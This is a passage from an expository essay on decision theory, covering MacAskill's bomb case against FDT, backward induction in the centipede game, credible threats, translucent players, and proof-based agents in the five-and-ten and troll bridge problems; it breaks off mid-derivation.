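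But the passengers can't get off in mid-air, and the gambler has already placed his bet, whereas the man can still take Right. He is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that this particular plane will crash, and who would obviously stay on the ground. FDT's supporters can answer that the predictor forecasts the man's readiness to take Right, while no one forecasts the passenger's readiness to turn back. A plan to take Left unless there is a bomb there leads her to put one there. This is a strong argument against adopting the exception beforehand, but the bomb now in front of him will still kill him if he takes Left.

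In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov treats the bomb as he treats the full transparent box. In his view, if the man's policy is to take Left, the scene exists almost entirely in the predictor's imagination, so the example misleads readers who assume the scene is real. The predictor's error rate is 10⁻²⁴, so the presence of the bomb, her accuracy and the man's taking Left nearly contradict each other.

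A near contradiction can still come true. MacAskill stipulates that the bomb is there and that the predictor sometimes errs, and both are consistent with the man taking Left. If he does, he is the one person in a trillion trillion whom she got wrong, and he burns to death. Achmiz asks what the man should do if this rare case occurs. Defenders of FDT reply that we shouldn't treat the prediction as given, because then the man would almost certainly take Right and there would be little left to decide. But a fixed prediction doesn't force the man to act as predicted, since the predictor can err. The rarity of the case supports the plan to take Left, but FDT must also give a recommendation when the case occurs, and it still recommends Left.

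Demski would object to starting there. He holds that a decision problem should always be stated with an account of how agents come to face it, and that we should judge an agent by how he handles the whole arrangement. MacAskill's story includes such an account, since it describes the prediction and its error rate. A causal theorist can accept this history as evidence about what is in the box but deny that it matters once the man can see the bomb.

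### Doubting the predictor, or oneself

A real person in the room would have good reason to doubt the story. Achmiz says it would make more sense to doubt the predictor's astonishing record than the bomb in plain view. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor puts a bomb in Left whatever she forecasts. Planning to take Left then carries a risk of death of about 10⁻⁹, and it is the better plan only if D is below about $100 billion. If a man who was sure he would take Left then saw a bomb there, the odds would be about 10¹⁵ to 1 that she was this kind of predictor rather than an honest one who had made a mistake. So FDT could sensibly recommend Right to many people in such a room. MacAskill's case rules out this doubt by fixing what the man believes.

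The man might also doubt that he is real, since the predictor used a simulation. If he is the simulation, taking Left saves the real man $100. With the transparent boxes, this kind of reasoning led even a follower of CDT to take one box, whatever he expected himself to do. Here the answer depends on his expectation, even if the simulated man cares about the real one:

- If he expects to take Left, he is almost certainly the simulation, because a real man with that plan sees a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases. Left then risks D with a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ to save $100, as in the sum from before the prediction.
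- If he expects to take Right, the simulation and the real man both see a bomb, so he is equally likely to be either. Left then carries an even chance of burning to death, and he should take Right.

Either expectation supports itself, so the simulation gives a causal theorist no reason to switch from Right to Left. A man who cares only about himself has even less reason to switch, because he gains nothing by saving someone else $100 if he is simulated, and Left kills him if he is real.

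### Committing in advance

MacAskill suggests a way to keep FDT's appeal without taking Left. His "global" version of CDT evaluates acts, characters, rules and anything else by their effects. On this view, it can be best to be someone who pays the driver, even though paying is a mistake. He sees no paradox in a rational disposition leading to an irrational act. Demski wants the levels to agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy picks the best act.

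A related proposal treats FDT and updateless theories as advice about commitment. Almost everyone agrees that someone who could bind himself beforehand to refuse blackmail, or to pay the driver, should do so. But he can't foresee every such case, so he makes one general commitment to do whatever it would have been best to bind himself to do. If he later meets the bomb, he works out that his earlier self would have accepted a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death to save $100, and takes Left. He does this out of loyalty to his earlier self, and need not believe that it changes the past or that it is the rational act.

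This makes the choice easier to understand, since people sometimes keep resolutions even when doing so harms them greatly. Whether anyone could keep this one in front of a bomb is a question for psychology. The proposal also depends on when the man commits. Suppose he considers binding himself on the day before he enters the room, long after the predictor has died. Left already holds a bomb or it doesn't, so the commitment with the best effects is to take Left if it is empty and Right otherwise. He has reason to prefer an unconditional commitment to Left only if he makes it before the simulation, or if he supposes that the simulation's commitment varies with his own. That supposition is part of FDT, so commitment alone does not replace FDT. Procreation is an even harder case for the proposal, because nobody can bind himself before he exists.

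Schwarz would get some of the same benefits by changing what agents want. A proud follower of CDT who would rather expose a blackmailer than submit to her has no reason to abandon his plan when he is blackmailed, and blackmailers will tend to avoid him. To take Left for a similar reason, the man would have to care more about keeping to his plan than about staying alive.

An exchange between two commenters on the critique shows where the commitment reading and FDT differ. One observes that even a selfish man would want to bind himself, before opening his eyes, to take Left. The other replies that he did not bind himself, and that taking Right is rational given what he cares about. The first agrees. On the commitment reading, the man has no earlier promise to keep, but under FDT he should still take Left, because that recommendation never depended on a promise.

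*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 reply to MacAskill and Schwarz, argues that decision theory starts to become game theory whenever a predictor forecasts what someone would do in a situation that may not arise. The man with the bomb is then in a similar position to someone deciding whether to pay a blackmailer. A policy of refusing to pay is useful because it discourages threats, but refusing looks irrational in the rare case where a threat comes anyway.

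## Moves that rational players never make in a game

Game theorists were already arguing about situations that never arise in the 1980s and 1990s. When players take turns, the first move can depend on what would happen at later moves, and if everyone plays well, the game may end before anyone gets to them. The standard example is the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, includes a version with three moves. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and each can stop the game or pass:

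| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

Both players care only about their own payoffs. Backward induction solves the game by starting at the end:

1. At move 3, Ann gets 4 by stopping and 3 by passing, so she stops.
2. At move 2, Bob gets 4 by stopping. If he passes, Ann stops at move 3 and he gets 3, so he stops.
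3. At move 1, Ann gets 2 by stopping. If she passes, Bob stops and she gets 1, so she stops.

The game ends immediately, although both players would have got more if each had passed once. Ann stops because of what Bob would do at move 2, and he would do it because of what she would do at move 3. If both are rational, they never make either of those moves.

### If Bob has to move

Suppose Ann passes anyway. In their lectures *Epistemic Game Theory*, Pacuit and Roy (2012) give two explanations Bob might consider. Ann may have expected him to pass, because she doubted his rationality or was wrong about what he expected of her. Or she may have made a mistake. Either way, the players did not start with the shared knowledge of each other's rationality that the solution relies on, so it is unclear why Bob should still expect Ann to play rationally at move 3.

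If Ann's pass was a mistake, she might make another. Let *q* be the chance, in Bob's view, that she would pass at move 3. He gets 4 by stopping and (1 − *q*) × 3 + *q* × 6 = 3 + 3*q* by passing, so he should pass if *q* is above one third. But Ann may foresee that passing would lead him to expect another mistake. She gets 2 by stopping. If she passes, she gets 1 if he stops and 4 if he passes, so passing is better for her if she thinks the chance that he will pass is above one third. In that case her pass was not a mistake, and Bob has no reason to expect one at move 3.

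The economist Ken Binmore questioned backward induction in 1987. He claimed that rational players would not necessarily return to the solution after someone departed from it, and he later described this claim as generally accepted.

Robert Aumann nevertheless proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that play follows backward induction if the players' rationality is common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In Aumann's model, each player has a strategy that covers every move she might have to make. A player is rational if there is no move at which she knows that another strategy would give her a higher payoff from there on. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) reproduces the proof, which follows the same order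 as the three steps above. Ann's strategy must be to stop at move 3, and Bob knows this, so his must be to stop at move 2.

"Knows" here refers to what the players know before the game starts. Ann never passes in any situation the theorem covers, so it has no implications for what Bob would think if she did. The theorem therefore avoids the paradox, but it is no help to Bob if he does get a turn.

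Aumann later found a proof for the centipede game that assumes rationality only at moves the players actually reach. Suppose this kind of rationality is common knowledge and play reaches move 3. Ann stops there and Bob gets 3. But when Bob passed at move 2, he knew she would do this, and he could have had 4 by stopping, so he was irrational at a move he reached. Play therefore never gets beyond move 2. If it reached move 2, Bob would stop, and Ann would have knowingly accepted 1 instead of 2 by passing at move 1. So she stops at move 1.

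This proof still compares what players do with what they could have done. It works because the alternative at each step is to stop, and the rules specify the payoff from stopping. Aumann notes that in other games, common knowledge of this weaker kind of rationality does not always lead to the backward-induction outcome. For those games, we still need to say what players would do at moves they never reach.

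### What Bob would know

In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker (1996) applied the closest-worlds account of counterfactuals to moves that are never reached and found that common knowledge of rationality need not lead to backward induction.

Pacuit and Roy present his counterexample. The order of moves is the same, but Ann and Bob now always get equal payoffs. Stopping gives each of them 2 at move 1, 1 at move 2 and 0 at move 3, and if nobody stops, each gets 3. Backward induction recommends passing every time. Suppose, however, that the players have these strategies, and that both know it:

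- Ann stops at move 1, but would pass at move 3.
- Bob would stop at move 2.

Ann is rational to stop, because she would get only 1 if she passed. Bob is irrational by Aumann's definition. He knows that Ann would pass at move 3, so he knows that passing at move 2 would give him 3 instead of 1.

Stalnaker instead considers what Bob would know if Ann had passed at move 1. In the closest such situation, her strategy is still to pass at move 3, but Bob is no longer sure of it. For all he knows, she would stop and leave him with 0. He doesn't know of anything better than stopping, so he counts as rational. Every player is rational at every move in Stalnaker's sense, and this is common knowledge, yet the players get 2 each instead of 3.

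This standard of rationality is lenient, since Bob meets it if he has any doubt about Ann's next move. If he had to maximise his expected payoff, stopping would be rational only if he thought Ann was more than two-thirds likely to stop at move 3.

Halpern (2000), in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, shows that both theorems are correct, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if the player were to reach this move" differently. Both keep the players' strategies for the rest of the game fixed when they suppose that someone reaches a move. Aumann also keeps fixed what the players know about those strategies, whereas Stalnaker lets a surprise change it. In Halpern's model, backward induction follows if we also assume that a surprise never leads a player to consider possible a continuation of the game that he had ruled out. Stalnaker's Bob violates this assumption, because Ann's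 pass makes him think she might stop at move 3, which he had ruled out.

Halpern's result explains the disagreement but doesn't settle how Bob should respond to Ann's unexpected pass. According to Pacuit and Roy, the dominant view in 2012 was that players should believe in each other's rationality until they see something that contradicts it. In the centipede game, Ann's pass is consistent with her being rational, since passing would be rational if she expected Bob to pass. Bob can therefore conclude that she is rational but has misjudged him, and a rational Ann stops at move 3. So he stops at move 2, and Ann, who foresees this, stops at move 1.

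This is a reasonable way to treat a stranger who makes one odd move, but it assumes a particular way of revising beliefs. In *Belief revision in games*, Stalnaker (1998) holds that the rationality of a choice depends partly on policies for revising beliefs. Someone who knew that Ann often pressed the wrong button would be right to revise his beliefs differently.

Ann's pass conflicts with what the players are supposed to know about each other, but unlike a different output from a fixed program, it doesn't conflict with mathematics. So there are possible worlds where she passes, and Aumann and Stalnaker can disagree about what is true in the closest ones.

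### Small mistakes

The economist Reinhard Selten had already found a way to avoid unreached moves altogether. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, supposes that players occasionally make mistakes. His method looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody would gain by changing only their own. In outline, it works like this:

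1. Give every option at every move a small minimum probability, so that players sometimes choose options they didn't intend.
2. Find an equilibrium of this altered game.
3. Reduce the probabilities towards zero, and see which strategies the equilibria approach.

Suppose that each player in the centipede game does the opposite of what they intend 1 percent of the time. At move 2, Bob gets 4 by stopping and 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 6 = 3.03 by passing. At move 1, Ann gets 2 by stopping and about 1.03 by passing. Both intend to stop, and this remains true as the error rate shrinks, so the method gives the same answer as backward induction. But Bob now gets to move in about one game in 100, so asking what he should do there involves no contradiction.

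The driver's tiny error rate in the hitchhiker problem serves the same purpose, as do the random actions that some programs take to test options they would otherwise never try. The drawback is that no player in the altered game is perfectly rational, though the imperfection can be as small as we like.

A more serious problem is that Selten's model treats players' mistakes as independent of each other. If Ann passes, Bob must treat it as an accident that makes another accident no more likely. This assumes an answer to the question on which Aumann and Stalnaker disagree. Suppose instead that one person in 100 always passes, and that everyone else intends to stop but slips 1 percent of the time. Someone who passes at move 1 is then about as likely to be a habitual passer as an ordinary player who slipped. The chance that she passes again is about one half, and Bob should pass too.

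### A threat that nobody carries out

Selten wanted to exclude strategies that prescribe unreasonable behaviour in parts of a game that nobody reaches. An important example is an empty threat. A shopkeeper has a town to himself, and a rival is deciding whether to open a shop there. If she does, he can share the market with her or start a price war:

| | Shopkeeper gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
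| Rival stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Rival enters, shopkeeper shares | 4 | 4 |
| Rival enters, shopkeeper starts a price war | 1 | −2 |

Suppose he threatens a price war and she believes him. She stays out, he gets 10, and the threat costs him nothing because he never has to carry it out. This is an equilibrium, since neither of them would gain by changing strategy alone. But the threat works only because she expects him to carry it out if she enters. If she thinks he would start a price war with probability *w*, entering is worth (1 − *w*) × 4 + *w* × (−2) = 4 − 6*w* to her, so she stays out only if *w* is above two thirds.

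Backward induction implies that she should not believe him. Once she enters, he gets 4 by sharing and 1 by fighting, so he will share, and she should enter. Game theorists call a threat credible if it would be rational to carry it out, and they usually accept only equilibria whose threats are credible.

Allowing for small mistakes, as Selten does, also rules out this threat, because sharing is better than fighting if there is any chance that a rival who intends to stay out enters by accident. If that chance is 1 percent, a policy of fighting leaves the shopkeeper 0.03 worse off on average than a policy of sharing.

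That comparison holds the rival's intention fixed while the shopkeeper's policy varies. Suppose instead that she can predict his policy, and that she does what is best for her in response except for a 1 percent chance of doing the opposite. The shopkeeper's expected payoffs are then:

- Policy of fighting: 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $1 = $9.91.
- Policy of sharing: 0.99 × $4 + 0.01 × $10 = $4.06.

Fighting is now the much better policy, even though it still costs him $3 whenever she enters. The updateless shopkeeper therefore plans to fight, for the same reason he would refuse to pay a blackmailer who could predict him.

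Game theorists who require credible threats can reply that the shopkeeper should change the game. In *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) explains that people who bring meritless lawsuits in the hope of a settlement can make their threat credible by paying costs early. Suppose $4 of the shopkeeper's costs in a price war would go on advertising, and he pays for it before the rival decides whether to enter. If she enters, he now gets $1 if he fights and $0 if he shares, so fighting is rational, and she stays out. He ends up with $6, which is more than the $4 from sharing but less than the $10 he would have kept if she could predict his policy.

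This advantage depends on the rival adjusting to his policy. If her policy is to enter no matter what he plans, his policy of fighting gets him $1 and her −$2. He would do better to predict her policy and share. When each can predict the other, the payoffs alone don't determine who should give way, and advice to choose the best predictable policy is incomplete until we know which player's policy responds to the other's.

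Bob's difficulty also arises when the shopkeeper plays the game repeatedly. Suppose he owns shops in 20 towns and faces a different rival in each, one after another. By backward induction, he shares in every town. He shares in the last because no rivals remain to discourage, so a fight in the nineteenth can't affect the twentieth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Yet it seems sensible to fight the first few rivals to discourage the rest. A rival who has watched him fight three price wars has to decide, as Bob did, whether to trust the backward induction argument or what she has seen.

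In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Robert Stalnaker quotes a textbook by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. They claim that events with probability zero are irrelevant in decision problems, whereas in games it matters what would happen if a player acted differently. Stalnaker thinks this contrast is an accident of how people have formulated the two theories. The hitchhiker problem supports him, since it is a decision problem in which what the hitchhiker would do in town matters even if he never gets there, just as the shopkeeper's response to entry matters even if no one enters.

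### Players who can partly see each other's plans

Most game theory assumes that if one player changed her strategy, the others would keep theirs. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) drop this assumption. They describe two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. A firm gains a little by suing and loses a lot if it is sued, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and someone might leak it.

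Suppose that suing gains a firm 1, being sued costs it 50, and each firm expects a decision to sue to leak 5 percent of the time. Each also expects the other to sue if it finds out. A firm that refrains gets 0, while one that sues can expect 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.5. Both firms therefore refrain, and no decision to sue is ever made or leaked. Each refrains because of how it expects the other would respond to a leak, even though no leak happens. The threat to sue back is also credible in the ordinary sense, because a firm that learned it was about to be sued would gain 1 by carrying it out.

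Halpern and Pass represent such beliefs with a function that takes the actual situation and a different strategy for one player, and returns the situation that would result if she switched to that strategy. A player is rational if she expects her actual strategy to do at least as well as any other, given what this function returns. If the function always leaves the other players' strategies and beliefs unchanged, the theory gives the usual results.

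If the function can return anything, the theory rules out far less. A strategy is then irrational only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. In the earlier game between two identical programs, cooperating can yield 2 and defecting can yield as little as 1, so a player may rationally cooperate. She may also rationally defect. In some games, the test still leaves each player only one choice. Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 3, both receive the lower number, and whoever names the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 yields at most 1, and any other number yields at least 1.5, so nobody names 1. Once players have ruled that out, naming 2 yields at most 2 and naming 3 at least 2.5, so both name 3.

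*Translucent Players* (2016) applies the idea to cooperation in social dilemmas where a player who switches from cooperating to defecting may be detected. With the payoffs for the two programs, switching gives a payoff of 3 if the other player doesn't notice and 1 if the other player notices and defects too. Cooperating is better if the chance of detection is above one half.

A causal theorist can accept all of this when the switch would cause a leak or a guilty expression. Two identical programs in separate rooms have no such causal connection. Under Halpern and Pass's definition, one of them could still cooperate if it believed that its copy's move would change with its own, because the definition doesn't require any reason for the belief. It takes the function from a switch to its consequences as given, as FDT does with the arrows in its graph.

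At the other extreme, players can see each other's plans completely. Halpern and Pass describe earlier work by Moshe Tennenholtz, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs before choosing a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program could cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of it and defect otherwise. When two such programs meet, both cooperate, and neither runs the instruction to defect. But if a program lacked that instruction, it would always cooperate, and the other player could do better by submitting a program that always defects.

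Tennenholtz showed that programs like these can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee for themselves. Halpern and Pass point out that this work has covered only counterparts of ordinary equilibrium, and that it is unclear how to define common belief in rationality for such players. Ordinary equilibrium doesn't require a response to be worth carrying out. In such an equilibrium, the shopkeeper can submit a program that starts a price war if the rival enters, and the rival's program reads it and stays out.

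## The five-and-ten problem and the troll bridge

A program that can read other programs can usually also read its own code. If it has a complete description of its surroundings, it could choose by proving theorems about what follows from each of its possible outputs and returning the one with the best result. Nobody would need to give it a graph of the problem or identify its copies.

Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) describes a program of this kind. The world is a program that runs the agent and returns a payoff. The agent is a smaller program that can read its own code and the world's. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent returns *a*, the world returns *u*". It then returns the *a* with the highest *u* it has found.

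In Newcomb's problem, this agent can prove from the world's code alone that if it takes one box, it gets $1,000,000, and that if it takes both, it gets $1,000, so it takes one box. The "if" in these theorems is the material conditional, which is true whenever its if-clause is false. Since the agent doesn't take both boxes, it is also true in this sense that if it takes both, it gets a billion dollars. But the agent acts only on what it can prove. Slepnev argues that it can't prove this, because if it did, it would take both boxes to get the billion, and the statement it had proved would be false.

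The agent can't use the same argument to prove that it will take one box. The argument assumes that the agent's mathematics is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So the agent can work out what to do even if it can't prove beforehand that it will do it.

### Best outcome first

Soares and Fallenstein turn this idea into a definition of the best choice. Their procedure uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express claims about programs and proofs once we encode these as numbers. It works like this:

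1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the actions and ask of each whether arithmetic proves "if the agent takes this action, this outcome results".
3. Return the first action for which there is a proof.
4. If there is no proof for any action and outcome, return the first action on the list.

For the two identical programs in the prisoner's dilemma, the procedure first tries the payoff of 3. A program gets 3 only if it defects while its copy cooperates, which can't happen, so the procedure finds no proof for either move. It then tries the payoff of 2. If the program cooperates, its copy does too, and both get 2. Arithmetic can prove this from the code, so the procedure returns "cooperate". The proof has to establish that the other program computes the same function, so the procedure needs no separate method for finding copies.

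There is a gap in this explanation. If arithmetic could prove that the program doesn't cooperate, it could also prove that cooperating yields 3, or anything else. Soares and Fallenstein show how much harm this can do with a program that always returns "Low". The available actions are High, Med and Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. We ask the procedure which action would be best for this program, and it happens to consider Med before High:

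1. It asks whether arithmetic proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3".
2. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, since its code always returns Low.
3. The conditional therefore has a provably false if-clause, and arithmetic proves it.
4. The procedure names Med as the best action, although Med is worth 2 and High is worth 3.

This mistake can't occur when the procedure analyses itself. Suppose it were provable in arithmetic that the procedure will not take a certain action. It would then also be provable that if the procedure takes this action, it gets the best outcome. The procedure looks for proofs about the best outcome first, so it would return either this action or another one with a proof of the same outcome. It can't return this action, because a falsehood would then be provable in arithmetic. So it returns another action, and because the if-clause of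 the proof about that action is true, the procedure gets the best outcome. A misleading proof about an action it doesn't take therefore never leaves it with a worse outcome. This argument doesn't apply to the program that always returns Low, because that program's output doesn't depend on what can be proved about it.

The procedure needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop, and hence whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not write a program that someone could run. More seriously, the procedure works only if there is a proof of what an action leads to. There may be none if chance affects the outcome, or if other agents are looking for proofs about what this one will do. The procedure also fails even on a program that always returns Low, so it isn't a general way to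 work out what would follow if a program returned something else.

### If I take the ten, I get nothing

A slightly different search can go wrong even when the agent analyses itself. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants only money. Demski and Garrabrant give the code for an agent, A, and a world, U, each of which can refer to the other. The agent's code is:

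1. Spend some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if A returns 5, U returns *x*, and if A returns 10, U returns *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If this turns up a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

The world's code is simpler:

1. If A returns 10, return 10.
2. If A returns 5, return 5.

It looks as though the agent will find no proof that the five is worth more, and will take the ten by default. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it takes the five. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to systems such as Peano arithmetic that can express claims about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. With □ standing for "it is provable that", the theorem is:

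□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it also proves outright. This may be surprising, since we trust the system's proofs and might expect it to prove this for every P. For example, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true" amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. A system that proved this would also prove that 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

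The proof of the theorem uses a sentence about itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P", and suppose the system has proved "if P is provable, then P is true". It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable.
2. L and the provability of L together give P, so P is provable.
3. If P is provable, it is true. So P is true.
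4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L is provable, then P. That is L itself, so the system has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

For the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0". The agent's system can prove P in this way:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the agent has time to find.
2. The agent's search then turns up a proof in which the five is worth more than the ten, so it returns 5.
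3. The world's code returns 5 when the agent does, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so "if A returns 10, U returns 0" has a false if-clause, and the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The system can follow this reasoning, because it has both programs' code.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.

The agent finds the proof, concludes that taking the ten would get it nothing, and takes the five. Because the agent can search for proofs for only a limited time, a rigorous version of the argument needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which exists but requires further assumptions.

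Step 2 of the derivation uses the agent's own rule to go from "there is a proof" to "the agent returns 5". Without that step, nothing would connect the existence of a proof to what the agent does, and the if-clause about the ten would not be provably false. The world's code never makes the ten worth 0, and someone who knew that code but not the agent's could prove only that the ten is worth 10.

Demski and Garrabrant call a derived claim of this kind a spurious counterfactual. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the ten. It has made no logical error, since everything it has proved is true. Searching longer wouldn't help, because that makes the agent more likely to find the proof. It also never takes the ten, so it never learns from experience that doing so would get it $10.

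Checking an agent's beliefs for accuracy would not reveal the problem either. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 essay describes a world that gives an agent 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent relies on a module that assigns 99 percent probability to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and 99 percent to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent therefore takes action 2. Both statements are then true, so the module scores very well for accuracy, even though relying on it meant the agent received 995 less than it would have for action 1.

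Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent's code is lopsided, because it takes the five if it finds a certain proof and the ten by default. A more even-handed agent could look for any proofs about what each bill is worth and take the better one. Its choice would depend on which proofs it finds first. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the ten, because it is easy to prove from the world's code that each bill is worth its face value. But if we replace the world with an equivalent program that is much harder to analyse, those proofs become longer. The spurious proofs stay about the same length, because they depend on the agent's code and not the world's, so the agent may find one of them first.

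### Doing what you have proved you won't do

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly which search orders are safe. His agent has a halting oracle and knows its own search order. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

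Suppose this agent first checks whether the payoff is 0 for the ten and whether it is 5 for the five. If arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, it also proves that if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 0. The agent checks that payoff first, so it records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and takes the five. Therefore, if arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent doesn't take it. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, so the agent takes the five.

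If the agent instead checks the highest possible payoff first for both bills, a proof that it won't take the ten would lead it to record 10 for the ten. It would then have no reason to prefer the five, so the argument fails. Benson-Tilsen proves that for agents of this kind, checking the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result whatever the actions are worth. The bad derivation works only if the agent knows its own search order. Otherwise, it could not infer from "there is a proof that the ten yields 0" that "I will find that proof before the one that the ten yields 10".

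Vladimir Nesov had already proposed a more direct remedy, which people call "playing chicken with the universe". The rule is that if you prove you will not do something, you do it. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) sets out an agent that follows it:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that the system proves will follow from it. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
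3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev shows that this agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and his argument also works for the two bills. From the world's code, the system proves that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10. Suppose it also proved that taking the ten yields 0. A payoff can't be both 10 and 0, so the system would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. By the chicken rule, the agent would immediately take it, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, it never proves that taking the ten yields 0, and the agent takes the ten.

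If the system is sound, the agent never carries out the chicken rule, much as two of Tennenholtz's cooperating programs never run their instruction to defect. The rule still matters because it affects what the system can prove. Without it, the agent may take the $5 instead of the $10, so the rule can gain the agent $5 even though the situation it responds to never occurs and no predictor is involved.

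Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is harder to apply to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only raise the action's probability to something infinitely small.

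A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 essay suggests a way to tell spurious conditionals from useful ones. A conditional would be spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that its if-clause is false or its then-clause is true. This fits the five-and-ten problem, where the agent proves the claim about the ten by proving that it won't take the ten. But a conditional's usefulness for choosing shouldn't depend on how long its proof is in a particular formal system. Slepnev replies that he could change the system to make some proofs longer than others, and so lead the agent back into the same kind of trap.

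### Trying the other option at random

An agent in the real world can't be certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. This uncertainty keeps it from dividing by zero when it calculates the probability of an outcome given an act, but the result may still be misleading. Suppose an agent almost always takes the $5 and knows that it would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, which would then need repairs costing $8. Given that it takes the $10, it expects to end up with $2, so it takes the $5. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives a similar example to show that such probabilities can reflect what might make the agent take an action, which is irrelevant to what the action is worth. Demski and Garrabrant add that uncertainty about the situation doesn't help either. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason its way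 to taking the $5 on the assumption that it does.

The agent could instead use epsilon-exploration, which means picking an action at random with a small probability, epsilon. An agent that faces the two bills many times will then occasionally take the ten and learn that doing so yields $10. The agent mustn't be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. One way to prevent such predictions is for the agent to do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do, which is close to the chicken rule.

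Exploration goes wrong when someone predicts the agent's usual behaviour but can't foresee when it will explore. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, and the predictor always forecasts what it does when it isn't exploring:

- If it usually takes both boxes, it gets $1,000 each time. When it tries taking one, the opaque box is empty, and it gets nothing.
- If it usually takes one box, it gets $1,000,000 each time. When it tries taking both, it gets $1,001,000.

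In either case, it learns that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. It therefore makes this its usual choice, and from then on it gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. A causal theorist would consider this the right lesson, since random trials are a good way to measure the causal effect of an act. But the agent can't learn from these trials what happens when it *usually* takes one box, because a random trial doesn't change its usual behaviour.

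Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with someone who explores at random and is applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants to hire someone who would never steal. A single random theft might pay well, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may dismiss it as an oddity. But if the applicant concluded that stealing was a good policy, the interviewer would notice and not hire her.

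Two identical programs have the same trouble if they explore separately. When one randomly cooperates, its copy almost certainly does what it usually does, so neither learns what happens when both change. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 essay proposed using randomness only as an aid to proof, by imagining that each instance of the agent has a small chance of being replaced by one that acts at random. Slepnev answers that this works only if the replacements are correlated across copies, which isn't realistic in the prisoner's dilemma. To arrange that correlation, we would already have to know which programs are copies.

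### A troll under the bridge

The chicken rule and the best-first search prevent the agent from wrongly rejecting the ten. *Troll Bridge*, an essay by Abram Demski, describes a problem in which such safeguards lead to another strange proof. Demski credits the mathematical results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". The agent can also wade through the stream. In the simplest version, a dumb reason means that the agent's system of arithmetic is inconsistent, so that it could have proved anything. The payoffs are:

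| | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | 10 | −10 |
| Agent wades | 0 | 0 |

Demski's agent looks for the highest payoff it can prove for each action. To shorten the derivation, suppose that it crosses if it finds a proof that crossing yields 10, and wades otherwise. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent's arithmetic can then prove C:

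1. Suppose that C is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if arithmetic proves that crossing yields 10.
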